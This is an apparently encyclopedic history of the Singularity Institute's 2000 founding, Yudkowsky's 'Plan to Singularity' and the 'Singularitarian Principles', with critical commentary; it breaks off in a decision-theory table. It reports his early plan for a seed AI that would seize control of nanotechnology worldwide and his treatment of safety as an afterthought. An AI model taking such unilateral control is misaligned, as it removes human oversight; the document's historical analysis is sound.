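# The founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000 and Yudkowsky's "Singularitarian Principles"

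## Who founded the Singularity Institute, and how did it come about?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI, below "the Institute") in Atlanta, Georgia, in July 2000 to build an AI that would improve its own design. The Institute, a US nonprofit, kept its original name until January 2013 and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. All three founders belonged to the same email list in the late 1990s, and the list's archive is the best evidence for how the Institute began. Narrative accounts of the founding were written years later, and they disagree about the day and about who the founders were.

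### Background

The "Singularity" in the name comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge (1993) wrote in *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, that the world was on the edge of a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. Technology would cause this change by creating entities with greater-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky adopted this meaning, using "Singularity" for the technological creation of a smarter-than-human mind and whatever followed from it.

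Vinge's idea appealed to transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. One transhumanist group, the Extropians, were technological optimists and mostly libertarians. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, with FM-2030 as third founding member, according to *The Subculture*, a history of the group. The institute published a newsletter, organised conferences and ran an email list, which was unusual at the time. Some members took new names, and the group had its own handshake, which ended with both arms stretched towards the sky. In September 1998 people on the email list spent two weeks debating Vinge's Singularity.

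Yudkowsky was one of the list's regular writers. He was born on 11 September 1979 and was 20 when the Institute was founded. A later copy of Wikipedia's article on the Institute, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, describes him as "mostly self-educated". *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology on Timelines, dates the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to November 1996, when he was 17, and his first design for a self-improving AI, "Coding a Transhuman AI", to 1998.

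Less is on record about Brian Atkins. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blogger's copy of Wikipedia's article from that year, describes him as an "internet entrepreneur" but does not name a business. According to the article, he and Yudkowsky met on the Extropians list after several years as participants there. Sabine Atkins, born Sabine Stoeckel, also came to the Institute through the list. The main source on her is the message she sent in September 2000 to introduce herself to the other subscribers.

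### From a mailing list to an institute

By the spring of 1999 Yudkowsky wanted a place for people who would do something about the Singularity. On 5 April he announced a separate email list for them in *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999). He said he was doing so because the Extropians list had too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. He would approve each subscriber himself. He barred philosophy and debate about whether a given future was desirable in principle; anyone who wanted to argue about such things could go back to the Extropians list.

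Many accounts date the list's launch to March 1999 rather than April, almost certainly because they copied an error in its charter. The charter gives the date as "Sunday, March 11th", but 11 March 1999 was a Thursday. 11 April was a Sunday, and Yudkowsky asked people in his covering message not to post before then.

Yudkowsky wrote in the charter that Singularitarians seemed "oversupplied with brains relative to money", so he would relax the entry standards for "any random millionaire" who might be interested. He hoped poor enthusiasts would learn some pragmatism from the "vaguely altruistic Internet tycoon", who would in turn learn some dedication from them. He was also thinking about business at this stage, and among the first things he promised to post were some business ideas and notes on the commercial potential of "Elisson", his name for the AI he hoped eventually to build.

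By the autumn he was looking at nonprofits. On 1 September, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians about the early days of the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology. He asked who had founded them, how large the first group was, where the early funders came from, how they had incorporated and what their charters said. "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know," he added, and asked readers not to take it as a promise. A few months later he was still complaining that he had no detailed history of Foresight to work from. Timelines dates the first mention on the Singularitarian list of a strategy document, then called "Creating the Singularity", to 17 September.

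That document became "The Plan to Singularity" (the Plan). Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, announced it on 1 January 2000 as a vision of how to reach the Singularity through AI, with 2010 as the target date. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a much shorter companion with the same date, set out who counted as a Singularitarian. He argued for an institute in the Plan. The surviving text of the Plan dates from April 2001 and includes notes from after the founding, but its table of contents in January 2000 already had sections on nonprofit status, leadership, the board of directors and how to get the organisation started. These headings show that he had at least taken up these questions half a year before the institute existed.

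The Foresight Institute held its spring meeting, "Confronting Singularity", in Palo Alto from 19 to 21 May 2000. Grigg (2000), an Extropian who could not afford to go, passed on the notice in *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute*. The guest list included the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the computer scientists Bill Joy and Marvin Minsky, and Eric Raymond, a spokesman for open-source software. Grigg expected Yudkowsky to be there too. The audience was close to ideal for Yudkowsky. He had named Raymond in the Plan as the kind of celebrity the cause should win over, and the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists a session on the risks of "run-away AI". Yudkowsky hurried out a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" on 18 May, the day before the meeting opened.

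It is unclear whether the founders came together at the meeting. Sabine Atkins later recalled a session that Yudkowsky had given on the Plan, with an audience that included another new member of Foresight, but she did not say where or when it took place. It could have been at that meeting or at the Foresight Institute's *2000 Fall Foresight Gathering* (2000), held in Palo Alto on 8–10 September, days before she wrote.

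By late June Yudkowsky had moved from Chicago to Atlanta. When fellow Extropians teased him about it, he answered on 25 June that one could swap a highway in one city for a highway in the other and not notice, "at least until your hubcaps melted" (Yudkowsky, 2000, *Re: Will Atlanta change Eliezer?*). He gave no reason for the move. The founding followed there about a month later, so the two are likely connected.

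### The date of the founding

In 2005, Wikipedia gave the founding date as 22 July 2000, while Timelines gives 27 July. Yudkowsky's note in the Plan gives only "July 2000", which fits both.

The articles of incorporation would settle the date, but neither account quotes them. The weekdays are weak evidence for 27 July, a Thursday, because a state office is more likely to have registered a new corporation then than on 22 July, a Saturday. But three people could easily have signed papers or agreed to begin on the Saturday, with the registration coming through five days later. In that case both dates would be right, but for different events. This is a guess, and it is safer to say only that the Institute came into being in the last third of July. By 2 August Yudkowsky was already asking the Extropians how it should pay him.

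### The organisation Yudkowsky had proposed

Silicon Valley was full of investors in the winter of 1999–2000, but Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, gave several reasons for choosing a charity over a company. He expected a race against destructive uses of nanotechnology, and thought that by the time a start-up had gone public and could turn to the real project, "the planet will probably have fried". He also expected investors to insist on keeping the software proprietary, which would mean ten paid developers, whereas an open project might have one paid developer and a thousand volunteers. Finally, he doubted that any venture capitalist would accept the purpose, which was "to bring about the end of the human condition", with profit as a pleasant side effect.

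The Institute also had a practical reason to be a nonprofit, since US grant-making foundations give almost exclusively to public charities, the class of nonprofit to which donations are tax-deductible. Yudkowsky still imagined companies growing up alongside the Institute. They would sell support for its free software and make some Singularitarians rich, which was fine with him as long as nobody mistook this for the goal.

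Yudkowsky did not want to run the institute. The Plan describes a "founder" as the person who files the tax returns, telephones foundations, talks to donors and gives interviews, and he said he was "extremely reluctant" to take that role even at the beginning. His own task was to work on the AI. He wrote that people who found organisations have a well-known set of personality traits, "and they are not mine". He invited anyone with energy, charisma and dedication to the Singularity to get in touch, and added that he would consider imperfect candidates.

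The most unusual part of the proposal concerns the board of directors, which under US law controls a nonprofit corporation. Yudkowsky described a nightmare scenario in which the directors lose their nerve when the AI is nearly ready to run. They are donors who once thought the Singularity sounded exciting but never came to terms with it. They stop the work, or they begin to meddle with the design and demand something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which Yudkowsky considered unworkable.

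On who should decide how to program the last AI, Yudkowsky wrote, "Well, me, of course," and then gave what he called an observer-independent answer: whoever knows most about the AI. He rejected a vote among Singularitarians, arguing that it would only hand the power to whoever decided who could vote. Once the design became a political question, he argued, there was no principled place to stop, and the government and every television commentator would have as good a claim as the board. He concluded that the engineers should settle it like any other engineering question. He granted that they might make mistakes, but thought a person who understands the AI intimately is unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal" on purpose. This argument addresses recklessness but does little to address an honest error by a confident engineer.

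Yudkowsky relied on the engineers' freedom to leave as their protection. The software would be open source, so that the Institute could not withhold it. Contracts would let the staff quit together, without penalty, and set up elsewhere. The Institute would publish its accounts and salaries, and departing staff could take the contact lists they needed, perhaps if ten or more of them asked jointly. The board would normally keep the usual power of an employer, but in an emergency the engineers could threaten to leave with the code. Yudkowsky admitted that a breakaway would be painful and would need at least one major funder of its own.

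A smaller problem was that, as Yudkowsky understood the law, employees could not make up the majority of a nonprofit's board, and in California the limit was 49 per cent. He could think of only two Singularitarians he wanted as directors, including himself, and he expected the Institute to employ both.

### What the founders set up

In outline, the Institute followed the Plan. It was a nonprofit, and it obtained public charity status the following spring (Yudkowsky, 2001, *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*). The job titles also fit a division between those who governed and the one who did the research. In an exchange on the Extropians list on 3 September 2000, preserved in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* (Atkins, 2000), Brian Atkins signs as "Director" and Yudkowsky as "Research Fellow". "Director" here probably means a board member rather than the chief executive, because Sabine Atkins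 used the same title two weeks later and explained that she was "one of the directors".

The title "Research Fellow" had a practical origin. Yudkowsky (2000) reported in *Research Fellowship rules?* on 2 August that several people had advised the Institute to avoid having employees if it could. He could therefore be either a contractor or a fellow, and a fellowship suited the work he would be doing until there was a coding project with several programmers. He did not know what paperwork this involved, and asked the list whether he had to file a tax form with the Institute and whether he could deduct health insurance. A fellowship might also have eased the problem of having employees on the board, but he did not mention that. The signatures do not show whether he was a director in 2000, though he had called himself a "nearly certain" member of the board in the Plan.

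After the founding, Yudkowsky added a note to the Plan that weakened the engineers' right of exit. He wrote that the Institute did not currently plan to develop its AI by an open-source method and that a private research team would do the work. His reason was that he now understood the problem better, and it seemed to need fewer people than he had thought. Public code would have made it easy for unhappy engineers to leave, but now their right to do so would depend entirely on their contracts. The question was not urgent while the Institute had only one researcher, and nothing from 2000 shows whether it wrote such a clause.

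### Who contributed what

Yudkowsky's contribution is the easiest to establish. He wrote the documents and the AI design, ran the mailing list that brought together the first supporters, and did the research. Judging by his questions about tax forms, he also did some of the administrative work he had hoped to leave to someone else.

Brian Atkins seems to have been the kind of donor the Plan called for. Yudkowsky had wanted at least one donor wealthy enough to remove the worry about money, but he had given up on approaching such people directly, since most of those he had in mind did not welcome unsolicited contact. They would have to read about the Singularity and come to him. Atkins was already a fellow Extropian. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits the initial funding to Brian and Sabine Atkins together. If that is right, the Institute began with its funders on its board,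 as in Yudkowsky's nightmare, except that Atkins had spent years among people who took the Singularity seriously. The posts of 2000 do not make clear whether he also did the administrative work of a founder.

The record is thinnest on Sabine Atkins. In *Introducing another Atkins*, her message of 14 September, Atkins (2000) wrote that she was 30, came from Fürth in Bavaria, and wanted to move into web development and system administration after working as a foreign-language correspondent. She had subscribed to the Extropians list since the end of 1998 and had met Brian, by then her husband, on it. She had only read the list, apart from a handful of posts under her maiden name. She had moved to the United States in July, the month of the founding, and her immigration papers were still pending.

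Later accounts differ on her role. The 2005 Wikipedia article lists Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins as the founders and does not mention her. The later version lists Yudkowsky as the only founder and the Atkinses as the source of the money. Only Timelines lists all three as founders, with her under the name Stoeckel. Her own message supports the fuller list, since she was a director within eight weeks of the founding. It contains nothing about what she did to set up the Institute or how much of the couple's money was hers.

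## What did the "Singularitarian Principles" say?

"The Singularitarian Principles" defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks that using technology to create greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works to that end. Four of its nine principles are part of the definition, and the other five describe attitudes that Yudkowsky expected most Singularitarians to share. The text in circulation today is version 1.0.2, which he revised on 19 April 2001, nine months after the Institute's founding.

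### The word "Singularitarian"

Mark Plus, who also coined other terms in the Extropians' glossary, invented the word "Singularitarian" to mean a believer in the Singularity. Yudkowsky dates this to 1991. In the Principles, Yudkowsky quotes an earlier definition, "not mine", of a Singularitarian as someone who advocates the idea "that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history". He changed this to someone who acts to make the Singularity more likely. He later wrote on the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, that Plus "didn't do much with" the word, so he asked Plus for "ownership" of it when he decided to build a movement, and Plus agreed.

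The remark is undated, but Yudkowsky was already using the word in the new sense in April 1999, when he announced his email list for people "interested in bringing about the Singularity". So the new meaning is at least nine months older than the Principles. By the end of 2001 the word was well established among the Extropians. More (2001), updating their glossary for the first time since 1994, listed "singularitarian" among the "obvious" terms still missing. Yudkowsky sent in a definition the next day.

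### From a strict test to a description

In the first draft, version 0.1, Yudkowsky tried to make every principle an absolute test that would work even for a Singularitarian AI. He had to add so many qualifications that most of the principles "ceased to be interesting". Only four survived as definitions, and he thought these failed to convey the spirit of Singularitarianism, so he kept the rest as descriptions. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) was already a document of this looser kind, presenting attitudes that Extropians held in common "to various degrees".

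Yudkowsky was flexible about the central definition too. A Singularitarian could value the Singularity only as a means to something else, think it merely better than the alternatives, or help out of curiosity. One could even take "Singularity" to mean drastic change caused by faster technological progress, which is hard to reconcile with a definition based on greater-than-human intelligence. He said he had no particular authority to define the principles, but he hoped they would hold the community together and, to some extent, "shape Singularitarians by shaping the meme".

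Some passages were almost certainly written after January 2000. Yudkowsky dated the term "Friendly AI", his name for an AI designed to have benevolent goals and keep them, to 2000, and he must have written the first edition in 1999 for it to appear on New Year's Day. The remarks on Friendly AI under three of the principles are therefore probably additions. The mentions of the Institute are harder to date, because he had already proposed an institution in the Plan. In one, he hopes that things will pick up shortly "with the creation of the Singularity Institute". That would have been odd to write in April 2001, so the sentence probably dates from before the founding or soon after it. Yudkowsky looked through the Principles in October 2000 and said they "need revision", so he may have changed them more than once.

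### The four definitional principles

The principle called Singularity concerns what people imagine the event to be. Yudkowsky thought the details should make little difference to what they do. Someone who expects rapid economic growth to end poverty should divide their efforts in about the same way as someone who expects the whole planet to become computers. In practice, he wrote, imagining the Singularity changes people. Those who try to imagine the most intelligent being they can begin to model themselves on it. They start to see parts of their own personality as merely human, and try to remove those parts or make better use of them. This principle is a strange inclusion among the definitions, since it makes a claim about psychology and sets no condition that a person could fail to meet.

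Yudkowsky treated activism as a test and graded it in percentages. Helping when a chance happens to come up scores 25 per cent, looking for chances scores 50, and planning and creating them scores 80. He meant the scale to measure will and dedication more than results, because talent and circumstances limit what people can do.

Under the principle of Ultratechnology, the Singularity has to be a natural event that people bring about with technology. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb was that pressing a button is technology and chanting a spell is magic. He also ruled out destiny, since nobody has a reason to work for an event that will happen whatever they do. Greater-than-human intelligence had to involve better hardware, so an AI or a brain implant would qualify but an inspiring new philosophy would not. He was strict about this because he expected publicity to attract "a lot of loonies" who might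 take over the word. He did not object to magic as such, and would perform a ritual for creating an AI if he were convinced he had found one, but judging from history he did not think it would work.

Globalism requires a Singularitarian to share the fate of everyone else. Yudkowsky believed that technology on this scale would affect all human beings in the same way, but he did not require Singularitarians to agree. He compared the term to "libertarian". A libertarian wants liberty for everyone, from whatever motive, while someone who wants liberty only for himself could just as well support a dictator. Similarly, a Singularitarian wants a Singularity for the human race. Yudkowsky did not require altruism, partly because several transhumanist philosophies were fundamentally selfish. But people who thought that the first group to build an AI would control the universe had to be willing to let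 a fellow Singularitarian build it first. He feared that if people who wanted a private Singularity took over the name, outsiders would call Singularitarians Nazis and be correct.

### The five descriptive principles

Apotheosis is the hope of endless life and growth for every human being. Yudkowsky wanted it to appeal both to transhumanists who would like to become gods and to people who want to end suffering, and he put himself in the second group. He wrote that 150,000 people die every day, and that he could face this and every other evil because he was working to stop them all. But he added, "It's not a promise," since superintelligent machines might have no reason to be fond of people and might break them up for their atoms. He had once been sure that a superintelligence would be highly ethical and that its ethics would take the form of kindness. In the 2001 text he still thought it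 would probably be highly ethical, but he marked the claim about kindness "unknown".

In Solidarity, Yudkowsky argued that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity as fast as possible. He reasoned that someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could choose only which came first. He thought the most likely disaster was nanowar, a war fought with molecular nanotechnology, whereas a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He argued that delay would not change the choice, and that many people then living would die of old age in the meantime. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to go on living. Governments would also have to use coercion to enforce a delay, which would drive the work into secrecy, probably among rogue states or terrorists.

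He then considered the worst case, in which people somehow knew for a fact that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, Singularitarians included. Yudkowsky called this the "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god associated with destruction, and wrote that it "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share". He thought that old age or a nanowar would be a more pointless way to die than giving rise to a superior successor. He ranked this outcome well below Apotheosis, and discussed it partly to reduce people's fear, since he thought a possibility becomes less frightening once a person has thought about it openly.

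The worst case weakens Yudkowsky's argument against delay, because a fast Singularity helps his grandparents only if they survive it. If it is certain to kill them, each year of delay gives another year of life to them and to everyone else who would live through that year. He is left with the claim that whatever replaced humanity would be better, and it would have to be better by enough to outweigh all the present and future lives the Singularity would cut off. He compared one death with another and did not consider the people who would never be born.

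Yudkowsky's confidence that the successor would be better came from the principle of Intelligence. He began with Vinge's idea that we cannot predict the future once minds greater than ours exist. A hunter-gatherer could not have predicted Socrates, and Socrates could not have predicted the nineteenth century. Yudkowsky applied this to ethics, arguing that nearly everyone in the past, including his own earlier selves, would have got the deepest questions wrong because nobody had yet thought of the arguments that now seem decisive. He believed that at least one equally deep argument was still undiscovered, and called this "the ultimate reason" he was a Singularitarian.

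This is a good argument against moral certainty, but it does not show that a more intelligent mind would care about the moral truths it discovered. Yudkowsky supplied that step by calling intelligence "the essence of morality". He admitted the statement was vague, and he later gave up the view. He also used the principle more modestly, as a protection against fanaticism. He wrote that he might be a fanatic but would not be a stupid one, and that "That's stupid" had to take priority over any ideology, including his own.

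Independence means that each Singularitarian pursues the Singularity as a personal goal. If all the others died in "a tragic trucking accident", the last one would carry on. Nobody has authority over Singularitarians unless they choose to grant it, and Yudkowsky applied this to himself, Vinge and the Institute. In his example, Alice has money, Bob has a plan and Carol has the skill to carry it out. Alice gives Bob a million dollars, and Bob hires Carol to write an AI. In Yudkowsky's view, Alice is not Bob's patron, Bob owes her no gratitude, and he has no right to Carol's obedience. Alice is using Bob to get the Singularity she wants, and Carol is using him to spend more time writing AIs.

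He called this egalitarian, but added that it "remains to be seen how well it'll work in practice". It should work as long as the three agree about how to reach the goal. If Alice decides that Carol's design is dangerous, she can stop paying, and Carol has no similar power over Alice. Yudkowsky did not rely on goodwill to prevent such conflicts, and part of the Plan covered ways for engineers to escape from a board of nervous donors. By the autumn of 2000 he was in much the same position as Carol, doing research at an institute that the Atkinses apparently paid for.

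The last principle, Nonsuppression, began in a mailing-list exchange. Edwin Evans had asked whether a ban on nanotechnology might postpone disaster. Yudkowsky (1999) replied on 1 September, in *Principle of Nonsuppression*, by quoting a "Transtopian" website whose author wanted research on conscious AI "curbed if necessary". Yudkowsky wrote that if such people got AI regulated, he might have no choice but to push for regulation of nanotechnology, and both technologies would end up with criminals and renegade states. He suggested that nonsuppression might become a Singularitarian principle, but said he was "still running the numbers".

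The author of the website, who posted as den Otter, answered within three hours. Den Otter pointed out that there were ways to curb AI without a government ban, and argued that frightening the authorities would probably lead them to tighten security around their projects, which would buy time. Den Otter also called suppressing the spread of nuclear weapons a great idea, and asked pointedly whether Yudkowsky was trying to "monopolize the definition of Singularitarianism".

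In the finished principle Yudkowsky conceded the point about nuclear weapons. He accepted limits on the spread of dangerous technologies and opposed limits only on their development, comparing suppression to "trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires". He argued that if enthusiasts for AI and for nanotechnology each tried to sabotage the other for their own advantage, both would lose, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A ban in the democracies would, in his view, hand the technology to worse people. He expected fear to spread as well, so that a law against nanotechnology would soon be extended to AI. He also thought nobody understood the future well enough to know which technologies it could do without.

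The exceptions are wide. Yudkowsky ruled out only initiating suppression, and he counted only coercion or attempts to crush a competitor as suppression, so retaliating against a project that moved against you was allowed. In the same thread in 1999, he had written that once Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, had a working version of the technology, he would favour "their immediately conquering the world" to keep anyone else from getting it. This is consistent with stopping the spread of a technology, but it would also suppress other people's research by force.

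### Who counts as a Singularitarian?

Plus's definition of a Singularitarian included people who believed that the Singularity was coming but did nothing about it. Yudkowsky's excluded them, as did Worley's in *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, a guide for newcomers. Yudkowsky did accept people who wanted to help but had found nothing to do. Similarly, *Singularitarians policy* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had welcomed to his email list anyone who was trying to bring about the Singularity, even if they posted nothing for five years. It turned away the merely curious, though an observer would find it hard to tell the two groups apart if neither posted.

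Yudkowsky calls someone a "posthumanist", not a Singularitarian, if they want to be the first person uploaded, meaning copied into a computer as a working mind, and expect to leave the rest of humanity behind. The distinction depends more on beliefs than on conduct. Another person who did exactly the same work and also hoped to become a god would qualify as a Singularitarian if they believed that everyone else could become a god too.

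The "Singularitarian Principles" allowed a religious believer to be a Singularitarian. Yudkowsky did not mind if someone thought that the Singularity would trigger Armageddon, as long as the belief was only a motive or a prediction and did not affect the engineering. Ideally, the person would mention it once at most. He thought someone whose real aim was Armageddon should use the name "Armageddonist". This rule works well when the religious and technical questions are separate, but it is less clear how it would apply to a believer whose faith affected a technical choice, such as which goals to give an AI.

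Surprisingly, Yudkowsky's definition includes someone who works towards a Singularity that they expect to kill everybody, themselves included. It excludes anyone who expects to survive while others perish, or who wants to live forever alone. *Singularitarianism* (steven0461, Trenor and Sotala, 2013) later described the original stance as aiming at a singularity "for the benefit of humanity as a whole". Most people involved hoped for this, but it comes from the optional principle of Apotheosis.

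Den Otter, a critic of Yudkowsky, is a borderline case. The Transtopian text called on people to pass through the Singularity and become superintelligences, preferably by uploading, and to restrain AI in the meantime. Den Otter could meet all four definitional principles and break only Nonsuppression. Yudkowsky had classed that principle as descriptive, so on his own terms he could not have excluded den Otter for wanting AI curbed.

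### Kurzweil's looser definition

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word "Singularitarian" better known in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which has a chapter called "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". He defines a Singularitarian as anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life. Unlike the "Principles", this definition includes well-informed believers who do nothing to bring the Singularity about. It also does not require anyone to share the fate of humanity.

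Kurzweil and Yudkowsky also meant different things by "Singularity". Kurzweil described a period of technological change so rapid that it irreversibly transforms human life. Yudkowsky, according to *The Singularity Wars*, an essay about the organisations that used the word, favoured the "Intelligence Explosion", in which self-improving machines quickly become far more intelligent than people. Kurzweil's broader usage spread, and some writers now call anyone who predicts a Singularity a "Singularitarian", which is close to what Plus meant in 1991. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* defines the position as a set of views about AI, and its author uses the label for himself on his business card. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists should call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

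### Was it a religion?

Critics have long mocked the Singularity as "the rapture of the nerds", and the comparison to religion is still common. Metz (2025), in *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*, a New York Times article of 4 August, described the Rationalists, a community that grew up largely around Yudkowsky's later writing. He called their Berkeley headquarters "a temple to the pursuit of artificial intelligence" and noted its stained-glass windows. He also wrote, in a passage reprinted in The Nerd Reich's *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley*, that one of their main beliefs is that AI can give people a better life if it does not destroy humanity first. ZMD (2025), in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, told Metz a week later that he had pushed the religious angle too hard for a news article.

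Others have made the charge more broadly. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein finds gods, moral codes and threats of damnation in the technology industry's ideas about AI. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the philosopher Émile P. Torres treats those who fear that AI will end humanity and those who want to speed up its development as followers of the same faith who disagree about how the world ends.

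Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. As early as 1996 he wanted to present the idea of the Singularity without the Extropian "cult phenomenon", words that another subscriber quoted in a reply to him. He wrote in the Principles that they "surely are not articles of faith", and that Singularitarians were not "sitting in a circle chanting over a computer". The principle of Ultratechnology excludes the supernatural, and the principle of Independence rejects authority. Early versions of the Alignment Forum's wiki entry contain a similar defence, that the movement has no authoritarian dogma, requires no mystical beliefs and does not punish unbelievers. Worley told newcomers that the Principles were "just his ideas", meaning Yudkowsky's.

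These replies address the supernatural and obedience, but not the resemblance to religion in what people hoped for. Under Apotheosis, Yudkowsky offered endless life, an end to all suffering, and freedom from the ordinary guilt of living comfortably while others suffer. Under Singularity, he described people reshaping themselves in the image of a higher being. His ban on destiny did not hold for long, since Worley wrote that Singularitarians regard the Singularity as inevitable. The remark about chanting is also awkward given an exchange in October 2000. Elaine Walker told the Extropians that she liked an older version of their principles because they were easy to remember and to chant, and Yudkowsky replied that she seemed to care about the same qualities as he did and asked what she thought of his.

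The resemblance is real, but it has no bearing on whether machines can become more intelligent than people or what would happen if they did. It is still a good reason to examine the believers' arguments carefully, because people find it easy to accept an argument that promises them eternal life.

Yudkowsky had some authority over the movement in practice, although the "Singularitarian Principles" said it had no authorities. He had obtained the rights to the word "Singularitarian", written its definition and approved every subscriber to the movement's email list. He conceded that Independence might reflect his own philosophy more than the other principles did, and called Independence "a potential rather than an actuality".

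## What was the Institute founded to build, and was safety part of it?

The founders wanted to build a seed AI, a program that starts below human ability and repeatedly redesigns itself until it surpasses humans. Safety was a small part of this from the beginning. In the Plan, Yudkowsky treated it as a set of precautions for the later stages and wrote far more about speed. By June 2001 the Institute had a name for safe design, Friendly AI, and a detailed document about it. The founders' intentions in July 2000 are harder to establish, and later accounts disagree.

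### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's strategy assumed a deadline, because he expected molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, to lead quickly to war. Powerful organisations would develop its military uses as fast as they could, try to keep them from everyone else, and use them at once for blackmail or attack. He thought that limitations built into nuclear weapons had prevented nuclear war, and that nanoweapons would lack those limitations. He found the exact course of events hard to picture, but wrote that his projection of a future without intervention "ends with the world being destroyed by nanotechnological weapons".

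Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010, and expected AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. These were "best guesses", but if they were right, AI would arrive ten years after nanotechnology unless somebody sped it up, and uploading was too far behind to catch up. He thought AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate, so he set 2010 as the target for a seed AI and said 2005 would be better.

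Yudkowsky also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would come first. In that case, the priority would be to get some fraction of humanity into self-sufficient stations in space. He thought the most effective preparation was to design a "brute-force" seed AI in advance, which would make up for its lack of intelligence by running on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible.

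### From a programming language to a seed AI

Yudkowsky worked out the steps backwards, starting from a design for a seed AI. Before dawn on 28 April 1999, he saw how a programming language he was sketching could lead to that AI, and he decided then to write the Plan.

The language, called Flare, would store its programs, its data and the state of a running program in XML, a text format that makes it easy to attach extra information to any item. Yudkowsky argued that people think by noting arbitrary facts about things, so a language that allowed such notes would be closer to human thought. He had half a megabyte of design notes but no finished design, and he admitted to "aggravated vaporware". He still wanted to begin with Flare because it was the easiest project on the list, he could hand it to another programmer, and the Institute needed an early success.

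Aicore, an open-source AI architecture, came next. It would provide general reasoning, and outside programmers would write modules for particular subjects. In Yudkowsky's example, a programmer describes how cash flow behaves, and Aicore applies its existing skills in planning and prediction. If it has learned to look for anomalies elsewhere, it soon learns to look for them in cash flow. Yudkowsky modeled Aicore on Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had produced new results in fields from game-playing to chip design. He considered Eurisko the only previous attempt at a true artificial mind.

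Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build, so he wanted an industry to grow around Aicore, as one had around the free operating system Linux. He offered businesses cheaper and more reliable software instead of the usual promise that AI would replace human experts, which he distrusted. Businesses would adopt Aicore to save money, extend it for their own purposes and share some of the improvements. Meanwhile, the AI would become better at understanding source code, including its own.

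The decisive step was a "self-optimizing compiler", an idea Yudkowsky credited to Dan Clemmensen. A compiler translates a program into the machine code that a computer runs. Once Aicore could read and write machine code as easily as it could Flare, it would be able to understand and improve every part of itself. Researchers would then add the abilities they had left out earlier and produce Elisson, the seed AI proper. If the Institute's own computers were too slow, it would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, at a cost of perhaps two million dollars.

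Yudkowsky expected Elisson to pass human-level intelligence quickly, since each improvement would make it better at finding the next one. It would then develop nanotechnology itself, probably in a couple of days, using equipment that the Institute would ideally keep in its basement. Microscopic machines would spread across the world until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. So his plan for winning the race was to build a mind that would take control of nanotechnology before anyone else had it.

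Yudkowsky called his development times "wild guesses". He expected Flare to take six months to a year to reach its first open release, and Aicore to take two to three years to do "something cool". Aicore would have few users for four years, which made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic" but left six years to reach the 2010 target. The schedule depended heavily on businesses finding Aicore useful while it was still primitive, because they were supposed to supply most of the money and labour for later work.

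### Safety in the Plan

Yudkowsky did plan precautions for the stages before the final one. The second version of Aicore would let AI programs around the world exchange improvements, so he wanted it to have an interim goal system in case the programs began to improve without limit. The third version would be able to rewrite parts of itself, and he wrote that it should have a "safe" and fairly complete goal system, with "almost all the precautions we'd want in a real AI". He did not expect to reach even the second version for several years.

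Yudkowsky defined failure less cautiously, as "any event that sterilizes Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System". An AI that killed everyone and kept running would not meet this definition, because intelligent life would remain. He added that most Singularitarians wanted to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible, so billions of deaths would probably count as "at least a partial failure".

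His method for making decisions had a similar gap. He gave each possible future a probability and a value, multiplied the two, added up the results for each action and chose the action with the highest total. In his example, action 1 leads to nanowar with a probability of 30 per cent and to the Singularity with a probability of 50 per cent. Action 2 gives 20 per cent and 45 per cent. He did not assign values to these outcomes, but the sum is easy to complete. If the Singularity is worth 1, nanowar is worth −x and everything else is worth 0, the totals are:

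- Action 1: 0.50 − 0.30x
- Action 2: 0.45 − 0.20x

Action 2 is better when 0.10x is greater than 0.05, or when x is greater than 0.5. Someone who thinks nanowar would be more than half as bad as the Singularity would be good should therefore accept a slightly lower chance of the Singularity to avoid nanowar. Yudkowsky said he never did the arithmetic himself. He thought rough relative sizes were enough, and that if small changes in the numbers affected the answer, this was the wrong method.

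The example treats every Singularity as equally good. If some would be disasters, a project can also do good by making a disaster less likely, even if this takes time. The invented figures below compare a fast project with a careful one, counting nanowar as −1.

| | Fast project | Careful project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of nanowar | 30% | 35% |
| Chance of a Singularity | 50% | 45% |
| Chance that a Singularity goes well | 50% | 90% |
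| Total if every Singularity is worth 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
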